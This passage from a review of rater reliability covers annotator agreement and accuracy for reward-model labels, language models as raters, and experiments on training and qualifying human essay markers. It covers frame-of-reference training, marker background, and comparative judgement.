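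A reliability of 0.9 means another nine raters from the same pool would produce averages that correlate at 0.9 with those of the first nine. Both sets of averages could still contain any bias the whole pool shares, because averaging doesn't remove it.

### From agreement to accuracy

Preference labels for AI training usually come without reference scores, so developers may know how often annotators agree but not how often they are right. Under strong assumptions, one can be worked out from the other. Suppose each pair has a correct answer, every annotator finds it with the same probability p on every pair, and their mistakes are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

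A = p² + (1 − p)²

and therefore

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

With 73% agreement, the accuracy of each label, p, is about 0.84. Such a label carries about 0.36 bits, compared with 1 bit for a perfect label on an evenly balanced pair. Identifying one rule among 2^1000 takes at least 1,000 comparisons with perfect labels and at least 2,750 with these noisy ones. Label noise can therefore explain a nearly threefold increase in the data a reward model needs, but not a hundredfold increase.

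The equation has a second solution, in which annotators are right only 16% of the time. Annotators who usually pick the worse response agree with each other exactly as often as annotators who usually pick the better one, so agreement data can't show which solution is correct. This is a small version of Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror-image problem. Researchers generally assume that annotators do better than chance, which is surely reasonable for most tasks.

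The assumption that all pairs are equally hard is much less safe. Suppose 46% of pairs are so easy that everyone gets them right, and the rest are so hard that everyone guesses. Annotators will agree on all the easy pairs and half the hard ones, which again gives 73% agreement, but their accuracy is now also 73%. This matters to a developer considering buying more labels. If pairs are equally hard and errors are independent, a majority vote of three annotators raises accuracy from 84% to 93%. With the mixture of easy and hard pairs, accuracy stays at 73%, because a majority vote of three guesses on a hard pair is no more accurate than a single guess.

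A developer can check for this by having at least four annotators judge each pair. Three aren't enough because, with only two options, the rate at which two people agree determines the rate at which three do. Four annotators would split two against two on about 11% of pairs if all pairs were equally hard, and on about 20% in the mixed case.

Shared bias does more damage than independent error. Suppose that on 20% of pairs the worse response is longer and more polished, and every annotator chooses it. If annotators are independently right 78.5% of the time on the other pairs, any two of them still agree 73% of the time, but their accuracy is only 63%. Adding annotators can't reveal the bias, because they label these pairs as unanimously as they label easy ones.

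The Rasch model has the same limitation. Adding one logit to the quality of every essay and one to the severity of every rater changes none of its predictions, so analysts have to fix the scale, usually by setting the average severity to zero. A "severe" rater is then one who is more severe than the others. The Council of Europe chapter advises that if the whole group might be too harsh, the organisation needs benchmark scores from outside it. The model also can't detect a shared preference for longer essays, because it will count length as part of quality. "Quality" in these models is whatever the raters' judgments have in common, and checking whether that is what the exam board wanted, or what is good, requires other evidence.

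### Language models as raters

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used these methods to test whether language models apply the same criteria as people. The study used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness. Raters answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from whether its sentiment was negative to whether it called for genocide. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same questions about 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people. The researchers then fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from people, and measured how the models departed from them.

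All nine models were less severe than the median human rater, which here means they labelled comments as hateful more readily. Higher scores indicate more hatefulness, so a strict moderator counts as a lenient rater. A single correction per model could account for this difference, but 30 of the 90 model-question combinations also departed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. Every model was more likely than expected to call a comment hate speech, and most were less likely than expected to say that one dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Based on the largest disagreements, Sachdeva and Boudol judge that the models took the extreme questions more literally than people did and applied the general label more broadly. Adjusting for overall severity would not correct these differences in how the models interpreted some of the questions.

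Conventional checks would have missed much of this. When Sachdeva and Boudol built a separate scale from the models' ratings of 5,990 comments, it ranked the comments almost as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The models also agreed well about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa) of 0.76. Yet they did not use that question's five-point scale as its designers intended. The thresholds were out of order, so a step to a more extreme answer could be easier than the step before it. This usually happens when raters hardly use some of the answers in between.

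Some of the models' judgments also depended on irrelevant factors. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly less likely to rate comments as hateful. These four also scored lowest on a general capability index. All nine were more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than their overall severity predicted, while most were less likely to do so for comments about gay people. These comparisons use human ratings as the standard, so they show where models and people differ but can't establish which is right about a given comment.

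*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people and language models find the same cases hard to judge. Eight people and 17 language models rated 1,600 summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted a Rasch model to each group separately and called the average distance between actual and expected ratings "residual hardness". The two groups' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37, but the rank correlation for hardness was 0.09. When the researchers kept only the three human experts and the seven largest language models, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the one for hardness stayed at 0.09.

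That contrast is striking, but residual hardness is a rough measure. It is based on a handful of ratings per case, and the noise would weaken the correlation even if people and models struggled with the same summaries. The Rasch model also gives each summary a single quality score for all four dimensions. A fluent summary with factual errors will therefore have large residuals even if every rater easily gives it the top mark for fluency and the lowest for consistency. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that hardness can reflect such features of the model as well as disagreement among raters.

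Differences between whole dimensions are harder to attribute to noise, since each dimension averages over 1,600 summaries. Consistency judgments were harder than the median 75% of the time for the models and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% for the models and 57% for people. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and stronger ones might well be better at checking a summary against its source. But with models like these, a developer who audits only the cases that human raters disagree about would probably miss many of the ones the models get wrong.

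## Experiments on how much training raters need

The novices who qualified after 20 essays were part of an experiment on how little training raters need. Attali recruited 48 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, without requiring any qualifications. All lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language, and two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree. Nearly half had little or no grading experience. The others had worked as teaching assistants, mostly at least three years earlier.

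The trainees scored essays from a college-level test on a scale from 1 to 6. They could open the question, the scoring guide, some scoring notes and the anchors beside each essay, but had no trainer and no discussion. After giving a score, a trainee immediately saw the correct one, which Attali had calculated by averaging the scores of 16 experienced raters. Nobody explained why it was correct. The session took 32 minutes on average and paid $6.

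An exact match earned three points, and a score off by one earned one point. Trainees needed 38 of the 60 possible points to pass, which they could reach with ten exact matches and eight near misses. Eighteen of the 48 trainees passed, and 14 of them then scored another 100 essays without feedback, finishing within two days. The experienced raters had already scored the same 100 essays. Each had been scoring for at least nine months and had read thousands of essays of this type.

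| | 14 new raters | 16 experienced raters |
|---|---|---|
| Median correlation with reference scores | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Variance from differences between essays | 62% | 64% |
| Variance from rater severity | 5% | 10% |
| Residual variance | 34% | 27% |

If severity counts as error, single scores from the two groups were almost equally reliable (0.62 against 0.64). The new raters differed less in severity, perhaps because they had just seen 20 correct scores, but their scores were noisier in other respects. For ranking alone, the experienced raters were slightly more reliable (0.70 against 0.65). By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of two new raters would rank essays more reliably (0.78) than one experienced rater.

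The new raters' lower correlation with the reference scores seems to come mostly from noise, rather than from different ideas about good writing. Raters who shared the experienced group's criteria exactly, but made random errors as large as the new raters' residual, would have had a correlation of about 0.79. Attali also estimated the quality that each group's scores had in common and found a correlation of 0.98 between the two, although the statistical model fitted the data only moderately well. The comparison with the reference scores also slightly favoured the experienced raters, because each one's own scores had gone into the reference scores.

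Attali was surprised that the new raters' scores depended less on essay length than the experienced raters' did. The new raters may have been less biased toward long essays, but noisy scores also tend to correlate less with everything, including length.

### Training or selection

The pass mark was less demanding than it sounds. The experienced raters gave 42% of the 100 essays a 4 and 47% a 3 or a 5. If the training essays had a similar spread, a trainee who gave every essay a 4 would have earned about 35 points, which was also the median for the 48 trainees. The 14 who continued must have done more than that, because someone who always gives a 4 can't tell good essays from bad ones.

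Selection probably explains a good part of their success. Even among these 14, points in the training session correlated at 0.73 with later accuracy. The seven with the most points had a median correlation of 0.82 with the reference scores, compared with 0.74 for the seven with the fewest. The 30 people who failed would presumably have done even worse.

Attali accepts that the successful trainees might have learned nothing and only applied abilities they already had. The experiment can't rule this out because it had no comparison group that scored essays without feedback. Attali's main argument against it comes from a 1961 study in which untrained readers gave every essay at least five different scores on a nine-point scale, while the 14 new raters never gave an essay more than three. But the earlier study had 53 readers, a longer scale and no qualifying test, and each of these would have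 increased the spread. Experiments that compare raters who get feedback with raters who don't are better evidence that people learn from it.

### What 20 scores can teach

The 52-bit ceiling for Attali's session assumes that all six scores are equally common. The experienced raters used some scores more often than others, so each score carried about 2 bits on average, and the 20 scores together carried about 40.

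Forty bits would be more than enough for a trainee who could already rank essays and only had to learn where in the ranking each score begins. There are about 97 million ways to place the five boundaries between the six scores in a ranking of 100 essays, and 27 bits are enough to pick out one of them. Learning an arbitrary ranking of the same essays would take 525 bits. This fits Attali's explanation that trainees arrived with a sense of which essays were better and used the feedback to match it to the scale. It doesn't prove the explanation, because a ranking that follows a simple rule takes far fewer bits to learn. For example, forty bits could easily teach someone to rank essays by length.

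Selection adds little by this measure. Admitting 18 of 48 candidates contributes log₂(48/18), or about 1.4 bits, per rater. Selection made a real difference to accuracy, but a test that more than a third of candidates pass can't be selecting for a rare ability. If only one online worker in a thousand could have learned the standard in half an hour, a group of 48 would probably have included none. It must therefore have been fairly common for these workers to have ideas about writing that were close enough to the test's standard, although the pass mark was lenient, so their ideas needn't have been very close.

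The total of about 41 bits leaves out most of what the trainees could read, including the scoring guide, the notes, the anchors and the essays themselves. The 20 training essays, at around 450 words each, came to about 9,000 words, and even without their scores they would have shown a trainee how good and how bad the essays tended to be.

Trainees typically spent less than five minutes reading the guidance before they started scoring. Neither this reading time nor the number of times they clicked on the materials predicted success. The guidance may still have helped. Struggling trainees may have consulted it more often, which would hide any benefit, and a quick look at the scoring guide may have been enough for everyone to learn that they should judge the essays on ideas and organisation as well as grammar.

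### How long a qualifying test needs to be

When training is this short, the test that decides who continues matters a lot. In *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, Ricker-Pedley (2011) asked 45 raters to score 75 essays as a calibration test and then another 100 as if they were scoring live. All the essays answered a retired question from the GRE, a US test for admission to graduate school. Raters who were more accurate in the calibration test were generally more accurate afterwards. The full test predicted later accuracy better than a ten-essay version, but the two versions gave raters the same pass or fail result 87% of the time.

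Whether the 87% is impressive depends on how many raters passed the full test. If 80% did, passing every rater without a test would match the full test's decisions 80% of the time.

Luck also has a large effect on short tests. Suppose the pass mark is 70% exact agreement, as it is for NAEP's longer scales. A rater who matches the reference scores 60% of the time in the long run has a 38% chance of passing a ten-essay test, and a 62% chance of passing at least once in two attempts. On a 75-essay test, the chance of passing at the first attempt is only about 4%. In *Rater Certification Tests*, Attali (2019) therefore argues that organisations should expect these tests to have fairly low reliability.

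When Ricker-Pedley made the rule stricter by also requiring raters to have no badly wrong scores in the calibration test, the results tracked later exact agreement more closely, but short tests became much worse at reproducing the long test's decisions. Badly wrong scores are rare, so whether a rater gives one in ten essays is largely chance.

The choice of accuracy measure also matters. In *Qualifying Essay Readers for an Online Scoring Network (OSN)*, Powers, Kubota and colleagues (1998) had people score one set of essays before standard training and another set after. Training improved accuracy, especially for inexperienced readers, many of whom then performed as well as experienced ones. Powers and colleagues concluded that a reasonable pass mark would be about 90% of scores within one point of the reference score. A rater who gave every essay a 4 would reach 89% on essays with the same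 spread of scores as Attali's. A test with this pass mark therefore needs plenty of very good and very bad essays to detect raters who stay in the middle of the scale.

### Which errors training corrects

Training seems to improve raters' consistency more easily than it evens out their severity. In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, Cushing Weigle (1998) studied 16 raters, half of them experienced, who scored essays from an English placement exam at the University of California, Los Angeles, before and after training. Before training, the inexperienced raters were harsher and less consistent than the experienced ones. Training narrowed both differences and made most raters more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained.

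This is nearly the reverse of Attali's pattern, where the new raters were similar in severity but their scores were noisy. The form of the training may explain the difference. Cushing Weigle's raters studied anchors and discussed the difficult ones as a group, while Attali's saw the correct score after every essay, which is a good way for raters to learn that they are too harsh. The two studies also differed in their raters, scales and essays. Cushing Weigle had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement in consistency could have come from practice.

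Experienced teachers may need even less training to become consistent. In Davis (2014), *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment*, 20 English teachers scored recordings from the speaking section of TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. They scored the first 100 with some scored examples but no rubric, and their severity and consistency were already typical of raters on a live test. Training with the rubric, explanations and feedback then improved their agreement with one another and with the reference scores. Davis suggests that the examples alone may have been enough for these teachers to use the scale. But every session included examples, so it is hard to tell how much the teachers learned from them and how much they already knew.

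Davis (2016) found in *The influence of training and experience on rater performance* that the most accurate raters went back to the examples more often and took longer over their decisions. This is compatible with Attali's finding that reading the materials didn't predict success, because Attali measured how trainees used the materials during training, whereas Davis looked at how raters used examples while scoring. Davis's result may also arise because conscientious people both check examples and score carefully, in which case telling a careless rater to check more often might not help much.

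Davis also tested whether comparing two recordings directly was easier than scoring them one at a time, and found that it was harder. Raters were worse at telling similar speakers apart when they heard them as a pair, and many complained about having to remember the first recording while judging the second. The advantage of comparisons over scores may therefore depend on whether a rater can look back at both items. An annotator can easily do this with two short written answers, but might have a similar memory problem with two very long ones.

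### Frame-of-reference training

The largest body of experiments on rater training comes from workplace psychology, where the raters are usually managers, or students playing managers, who judge employees. The most successful method in that field is frame-of-reference training, which gives raters a shared definition of each quality they will judge and examples of behaviour at different levels. Raters then practise on a recorded performance, compare their ratings with reference scores and hear why each reference score is right. Most training for essay raters now has a similar structure.

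Psychologists developed this method after an earlier kind of training failed. That training taught raters to avoid suspicious patterns, such as giving too many high scores or giving one person the same score for every quality. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training*, describes a 1980 experiment by Bernardin and Pence with 72 students. Students trained this way produced fewer of these patterns but rated less accurately than students with no training. The training hadn't taught them how to judge a performance. Someone who is good at everything should get high scores for everything, and a rater who varies those scores just to avoid a pattern will be wrong.

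In a 1984 experiment that Raczynski also describes, Pulakos randomly assigned 108 students to frame-of-reference training, training about error patterns, both or neither. Training sessions lasted 75 minutes. Students who received only frame-of-reference training rated most accurately, and those who learned only about error patterns rated least accurately.

A 1994 meta-analysis of 29 rater-training studies, by Woehr and Huffcutt, found that frame-of-reference training had a large positive effect on accuracy. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* quotes effects from the same meta-analysis of d = 0.77 on rating accuracy and 0.49 on observation accuracy for a related method, observation training, which teaches raters to observe and remember behaviour more carefully. Here d is the difference between trained and untrained raters' average accuracy, divided by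 the standard deviation. If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.77 means the average trained rater is more accurate than about 78% of untrained ones. The figures for observation training are less certain because researchers have studied it much less than frame-of-reference training.

Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated the meta-analysis with more than four times as many studies and again found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy. The size of the improvement depended on how researchers measured accuracy, and was greatest for Borman's differential accuracy and for raters' accuracy about what people had actually done. Differential accuracy uses the correlation between a rater's scores and the reference scores, so a rater who is a full point too harsh with everyone can still get a perfect result. Correcting harshness alone would not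 improve this measure, so the improvement means that raters got better at telling who had performed better.

That complicates the idea that brief training mainly teaches people where the boundaries between scores lie. One possible explanation is that people learn a good deal at school about what makes an essay good but much less about what an employer means by "decisiveness", so workplace raters have more of the criteria left to learn. The meta-analysis can't test this because it doesn't have the same raters do both tasks.

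### Practice, feedback and instruction

*Rater training*, an experiment published in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, separately tested the kinds of supervision that frame-of-reference training combines. Making practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. Instruction about the standards made raters agree more with one another but didn't make them more accurate than a control group. Earlier studies had used weaker control groups, which made it easier for frame-of-reference training to look effective, so some of the effects in the meta-analyses may be too large.

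The result for instruction illustrates the difference between agreement and accuracy. A lecture can lead raters to share an interpretation of a quality that differs from the one the experts had in mind. Feedback that compares their ratings with reference scores reveals the mismatch.

Practice without feedback gives raters no information about the correct scores, so it is less obvious why it should help. Raters may become more familiar with the form or learn how widely performances vary, and so apply the criteria they already have more consistently. Some of what looks like learning a standard is probably this gain in consistency, which counting the bits in the correct scores wouldn't measure.

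*Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs* also found that feedback on accuracy, without any lecture, improved some kinds of accuracy. In Attali's *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy* (2020), newly trained raters were more accurate when they received immediate feedback on about a quarter of the responses they scored than when they received none, a comparison the 2016 experiment lacked. Some raters got a written explanation of the correct score, and others got a structured form that marked the response's strengths and weaknesses. The form was at least as effective. Both groups saw more than a bare score, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the additional detail.

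Longer training isn't reliably better. *The Effectiveness of Training to Improve Person Perception Accuracy* (2012), a meta-analysis of programmes that teach people to judge others accurately, found that the method mattered more than the duration. *Restructured frame-of-reference training improves rating accuracy* (Tsai, Wee and Koh, 2019) tested a version of the standard training reorganised to counter people's tendency to start from an initial judgment and adjust it too little. Across five studies with 1,143 participants, the new version improved accuracy over a control group at least twice as much as the standard version did. In two of the studies, its ratings were also more closely related to the rated people's objective performance. Objective performance is a useful check because higher accuracy against a panel's scores could mean only that raters had learned the panel's mistakes.

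Raczynski randomly assigned 66 essay raters to train in a group or to work through the same kind of material at their own pace. He expected discussion with colleagues to help raters learn, but the two groups were about equally accurate on 50 essays. This suggests that raters may not need to train together, but it doesn't show that they can do without a trainer, because the self-paced raters still met with one individually.

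Studies of clinical exams provide evidence both for and against short training. In *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 36 physical therapists to 90-minute online training sessions or to studying the rubric alone. None of the therapists had examined students in this way before. The trained group agreed better with the reference scores. Practice and feedback helped even though the therapists already knew the subject and had the written criteria.

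By contrast, *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* describes a 2014 study by Weitz and colleagues in which a 90-minute workshop had no measurable effect on physicians' accuracy. Participants scored and discussed four recorded examinations. Afterwards, they scored more harshly than untrained colleagues but no closer to the expert panel. The study included only 21 physicians, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

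### Months of scoring

Most of these experiments ended soon after the training. *Frame of reference rater training issues* found that the benefits could last through a two-week gap before the rating task, and the trial by Watari and colleagues lasted a month. Exam boards need raters to keep the same standard for much longer, and longer studies of how people learn it have less clear results.

Attali describes research by Lim (2011), who followed 11 raters through months of live scoring. Some of the novices were unusually severe or inconsistent at first, but not in later months. In Davis's study, which lasted only about three weeks, the teachers became hardly any more consistent with experience after their training, though their agreement with the reference scores kept improving.

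*How do raters learn to rate?* (2023) followed 30 novices through four rounds of a semester-long certification programme for an English writing placement test at a US university. Their agreement, consistency and severity did not improve steadily. All three groups of trainees followed a three-stage pattern, which the study relates to the U-shaped curves seen in language learning. A child may first say "went", switch to "goed" after noticing the usual rule, and later return to "went". Raters who are beginning to think about a rubric might similarly get worse for a while. A programme that tested them only once, during this dip, could reject someone who would have become a good rater, and an experiment lasting a single afternoon would miss the dip.

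Choi and Wolfe (2020), in *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training*, tracked new essay raters during live scoring. Accuracy improved with experience on average, but the pattern of change differed considerably between raters. An additional training session raised accuracy on calibration essays by about 6%. The effect was smaller on the essays used to monitor live scoring. Choi and Wolfe attribute this to the requirement that raters pass a calibration test before scoring, which had already eliminated the worst performances and left less room for the extra training to improve accuracy.

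The raters in all these studies also knew a lot about what they were judging. English teachers listened to learners of English, physical therapists assessed physical therapy, and Attali's online workers read ordinary essays in their first language. Very little additional supervision can be enough for people like these. Someone who had to apply an unfamiliar legal code might need far more than 20 examples, and so might the 30 workers who failed Attali's test. Attali didn't train them further, so we don't know how many more essays they would have needed, or whether they would ever have passed.

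## Experiments that vary raters' background or withhold the criteria

If raters already know most of a standard, removing part of their training should do little harm, and the training should help people without their background more. Researchers at English exam boards have tested both predictions, mostly on the exams pupils take at 16 (GCSEs) and 18 (A-levels). These boards have traditionally hired teachers as markers. AQA, one of the largest, normally asks for a relevant degree and at least three terms of recent teaching, according to *The Effect of Marker Background and Training on the Quality of Marking*.

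### Withholding anchors and meetings

*What makes marking reliable?* (Baird, Greatorex and Bell, 2004) describes two experiments with GCSE examiners. In the first, all the English examiners had the rubric. One group got no anchors, a second got anchors from the middle of each band of marks, and a third got anchors that had only just reached each band. Each anchor came with feedback on why the principal examiner, who was in charge of marking the paper, had given it that mark. The three groups did not differ significantly in how far their marks were from the principal examiner's.

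The anchors did affect severity. *'Tools for the trade'* (Greatorex, Baird and Bell, 2002), an earlier account of the experiments, reports that examiners with mid-band anchors marked more harshly than the other two groups. Perhaps the mid-band examiners treated a typical essay for the band as the minimum for entering it. Groups can differ in severity and still be equally accurate, because a mark two points too low is as wrong as one two points too high.

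The second experiment tested the effect of the meeting at which examiners discuss how to apply the rubric. After history examiners marked a sample of scripts, the researchers divided the examiners into three groups. In one group's meeting, the principal examiner decided how to interpret the rubric. Another group met and decided by consensus, and the third had no meeting. All three groups had the rubric and anchors. When they marked a second sample, the groups did not differ significantly in how well their members agreed.

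Baird, Greatorex and Bell designed the experiments around the theory of communities of practice, which are close networks whose members learn from one another and share ownership of how the work is done. According to the theory, members learn more easily when the hierarchy is flat, so it favours the consensual meeting. Neither meeting helped, and Greatorex and colleagues suggest this was because the examiners already belonged to such communities. They had marked a different History paper the previous summer, and many of their habits may have come from the wider community of History teachers. This background, together with the new paper's rubric, could have been enough to keep their marking consistent.

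Greatorex and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation. The questions may have produced answers unusually close to the descriptions in the rubric, making them easy for anyone to mark.

The 2004 article concludes that the results cast doubt on the theory's predictive value. This is fair, since a theory can't predict much if it explains good marking by the meeting when the meeting helps and by an older community when it doesn't.

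The History experiment was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. It had 45 examiners, with 15 in each group. A simple comparison of two groups that size would detect an effect of d = 0.83, the average for frame-of-reference training in the 1994 meta-analysis, only about 60% of the time. That average comes from comparisons with untrained raters, whereas the History examiners who missed the meeting still had a rubric and anchors, so any benefit from the meeting alone was probably smaller and even harder to detect.

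Even a much larger experiment with the same result wouldn't prove that the examiners shared a standard beforehand, because the meeting may have been useless. To learn whether it was useless or the examiners just didn't need it, researchers need to test whether the same training helps people with less experience, since a useless meeting wouldn't help them either.

In a survey that 35 of the 45 examiners returned, they rated the meeting and the rubric equally useful on average, at 6.25 out of 7, and the anchors less useful, at 5.4. One explained that it may take a meeting to establish what counts as explanation rather than description. Four said that meetings gave them confidence, but confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In *The 'Marking Expertise' projects*, Suto and Nadas asked maths and physics raters how confident they were, and the more confident physics graduates tended to be less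 accurate.

An experiment on A-level psychology compared 12 experienced examiners with 12 newly recruited ones, none of whom had marked these papers before. They all read the rubric and a written explanation of how to apply it, practised on 20 answers to each question, and discussed some of their marks with a team leader by phone. Half of each group also attended a meeting about five of the 20 practice answers to each question. The other half had only written explanations of the correct marks for those five.

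Accuracy improved on almost every question, but the meeting added little. It helped slightly with two-mark questions, but on the essays, new examiners who trained remotely improved more than those who attended. Since even newcomers largely didn't need the meeting, the examiners' experience is a less likely explanation for the History result. Written explanations and practice may be a good enough substitute for a meeting for both new and experienced examiners.

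The psychology examiners also became more accurate on a second, very similar set of questions that their training had not covered. They may have learned what kind of answer a psychology rubric rewards, much as Kemp and colleagues' learner learns what kind of bag to expect. But every examiner received some training, so the experiment can't separate this kind of learning from the effect of practice.

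On one four-mark question, accuracy fell after training, especially among new examiners who attended the meeting. The reason is unclear from the experiment, but a single team leader supplied all the reference scores for the short answers, and the leader's explanation of the question may not have matched the leader's own marking. The results also depend on only six examiners in each combination of experience and training. The essays were structured and factual, and a meeting might be more useful for essays that leave more to the examiner's judgment.

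Experienced examiners sometimes improve after training. *Online or face-to-face?* (Chamberlain and Taylor, 2011) randomly assigned 89 experienced History examiners to train online or in person. Both groups became significantly more accurate and more consistent, by similar amounts. *Thinking about making the right mark* (Suto, Greatorex and Nádas, 2009) gave each of 29 experienced biology examiners one of four combinations of meetings, personal feedback and written feedback. Their exact agreement with the reference scores rose from 74% to between 77% and 80%, and no combination was significantly better than another. Practice may explain part of these gains, but the examiners evidently still had room to improve.

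### Graduates and teachers

Suto and colleagues also gave experienced examiners and novices the same training. For each of GCSE maths and physics, they compared six examiners with six graduates in a relevant subject who had never taught or marked. Everyone marked 15 answers to each question, attended a meeting of five to six hours, and then marked another 50. The researchers classed a question as simple if a rater only had to match or spot items in the answer, and as complex if marking it took more evaluation. The table gives the rates of exact agreement with the principal examiner before and after the meeting.

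| | Simple questions | Complex questions |
|---|---|---|
| Maths examiners | 95% → 93% | 88% → 87% |
| Maths graduates | 92% → 91% | 79% → 87% |
| Physics examiners | 100% → 99% | 76% → 79% |
| Physics graduates | 96% → 99% | 67% → 77% |

This is roughly what the shared-prior explanation predicts. On complex questions, the graduates gained eight and ten percentage points, while the examiners lost one and gained three. Before training, the examiners' experience gave them an advantage of about nine points, and a day's meeting and 15 practice answers per question removed most of it. After training, Suto and Nadas found significant differences between the groups on only one of the 20 maths questions and two of the 13 physics questions. At the 5% significance level they used, chance alone would produce about one such difference in every 20 questions.

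Some of the examiners' early advantage may have come from familiarity with the questions, since only about half were new to them. The graduates also had more room to improve, and practice may again have helped.

The physics experiment varied only part of the relevant background, because a physics graduate probably agrees with a physics teacher about most physics answers. In *Towards a new model of marking accuracy*, Suto and Nádas (2008) recruited a wider range of people to mark 23 questions from an international GCSE in biology. After practising on 15 to 25 answers per question, experienced examiners matched the principal examiner 94% of the time, biology teachers 92%, biology graduates 89%, other graduates 88%, and people with no university education 87%.

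The spread is small partly because all five groups marked the 13 simple questions almost perfectly. Nearly all of the seven-point gap between examiners and non-graduates must therefore have come from the other ten questions, where the gap would have been about 16 points.

A rater's general level of education predicted accuracy on these ten questions better than education in biology did, and both predicted it better than teaching or marking experience. Suto and Nádas think the most likely reason is that raters mainly need to follow instructions and interpret the rubric as its author intended. If so, the useful prior is a general skill at applying written rules, including unfamiliar ones. A rater who already agrees with a standard may learn it quickly, but so may a rater who has this skill and doesn't share the standard. The ranking of these factors is uncertain, however, because marking experience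 and general education overlapped in the sample.

Rubrics for English essays tend to be vague, which makes them harder to follow to the letter. In *Is teaching experience necessary for reliable marking?*, Royal-Dawson and Baird (2006) gave 57 people the usual two days of training and had them mark 98 pupils' papers from the national English tests for 14-year-olds. The raters were English graduates, trainee teachers, teachers who had never marked, and experienced markers. The four groups were equally good at marking short reading questions and, more surprisingly, an open-ended writing task.

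The groups differed only on two Shakespeare tasks. On the reading task, the graduates' marks had an average correlation of 0.78 with the chief marker's, compared with 0.86 for the experienced markers. On the writing task, the figures were 0.74 and 0.80. Teachers with no marking experience did about as well as the experienced markers on both. Royal-Dawson and Baird suggest that the Shakespeare tasks required some knowledge of what pupils learn in class. Most English graduates have views about good writing, but they may not know what to expect of a 14-year-old who has spent a term on *Macbeth*.

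Royal-Dawson and Baird therefore propose hiring teachers for questions that have vague rubrics and depend heavily on the curriculum. Subject graduates could mark other questions with vague rubrics, and trained people without subject knowledge could mark questions whose rubrics list every acceptable answer. Under this scheme, a detailed rubric compensates for missing background. *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking* (Meadows and Billington, 2010), a larger study, compared 97 GCSE English examiners with 81 trainee teachers and 181 undergraduates, nearly half of whom were studying subjects other than English. Some questions were harder for particular groups to mark, but surface features such as the maximum mark didn't predict which ones, so the scheme may be difficult to apply.

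Overall, Meadows and Billington's groups were equally accurate. The examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates, although some undergraduates marked as well as the best examiners. With 359 raters, the null result for accuracy is much more informative than the one for History. It suggests that the knowledge needed to mark GCSE English was already common among students, or that they could learn it quickly.

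Suto and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Shohamy, Gordon and Kraemer that varied both background and training. Some raters of English essays were qualified to teach English as a foreign language and some weren't, and two of the four groups received training. Raters marked reliably whatever their background, and intensive training made them more reliable. If an important part of the standard had come from the teachers' professional background, the untrained teachers should have had a clear advantage over the other untrained raters. The raters may still have shared a prior, but it was probably something more widespread than a teaching qualification.

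*Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* questions the assumption, made in most of these studies, that the principal examiner is right. Under that assumption, a graduate who disagrees with the principal examiner counts as inaccurate even if most other experts would agree with the graduate. An experienced examiner could also look more accurate just from having worked with the principal examiner before. These comparisons measure how well people learn one expert's standard, and may exaggerate differences in the quality of their judgment.

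### Judging without a rubric

Comparative judgement removes the rubric as well. Judges look at pairs of work and pick the better piece in each. They judge each piece as a whole, as *A Collaboratively-Derived Research Agenda for E-assessment in Undergraduate Mathematics* explains. A statistical model, usually Bradley and Terry's, then turns their choices into scores. Developers also use the Bradley-Terry model to train reward models.

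A reward model must learn to score responses that nobody has compared, whereas comparative judgement only scores work that the judges have seen. Nobody tells the judges whether they chose correctly, so if their choices fit a common scale, they must have known most of the standard before they began.

Judges who compare pieces of work in pairs often produce a consistent scale. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) covered 49 assessments. A reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece, and 0.90 took 26 to 37. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 datasets in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* and concluded that ten comparisons per piece are generally enough. That is about 500 comparisons for 100 essays, because each comparison involves two essays.

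A scale can have a reliability of 0.70 even when individual judges don't agree well. The Spearman–Brown formula, applied to Verhavert and colleagues' figures, gives a reliability of very roughly 0.2 for a single comparison. A single score from one of Attali's newly trained raters had a reliability of 0.62, though for different essays. Comparative judgement makes up for weak individual judgements by collecting many of them. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* takes its title from the objection that the number of judgements, rather than the act of comparing, may explain the method's reliability. Answering this objection requires showing that the same number of ordinary marks would be less reliable.

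Comparing essays with each other isn't necessarily a good way to train people to mark. *Investigating a new method for standardising essay marking using levels-based mark schemes* (Greatorex, Sutch and colleagues, 2019) compared the traditional procedure for calibrating examiners with one in which they ranked essays from best to worst and then assigned marks. The examiners marked 50 History essays after each procedure. Their marking was significantly more reliable after the traditional one, although ranking did slightly better for the very best and worst essays. Putting essays in order may leave examiners unsure how many marks each position deserves.

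The highest reliability figures for comparative judgement come from its adaptive version, in which the software chooses pairs that seem close in quality, because comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one would add little information. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays compared by 23 judges.

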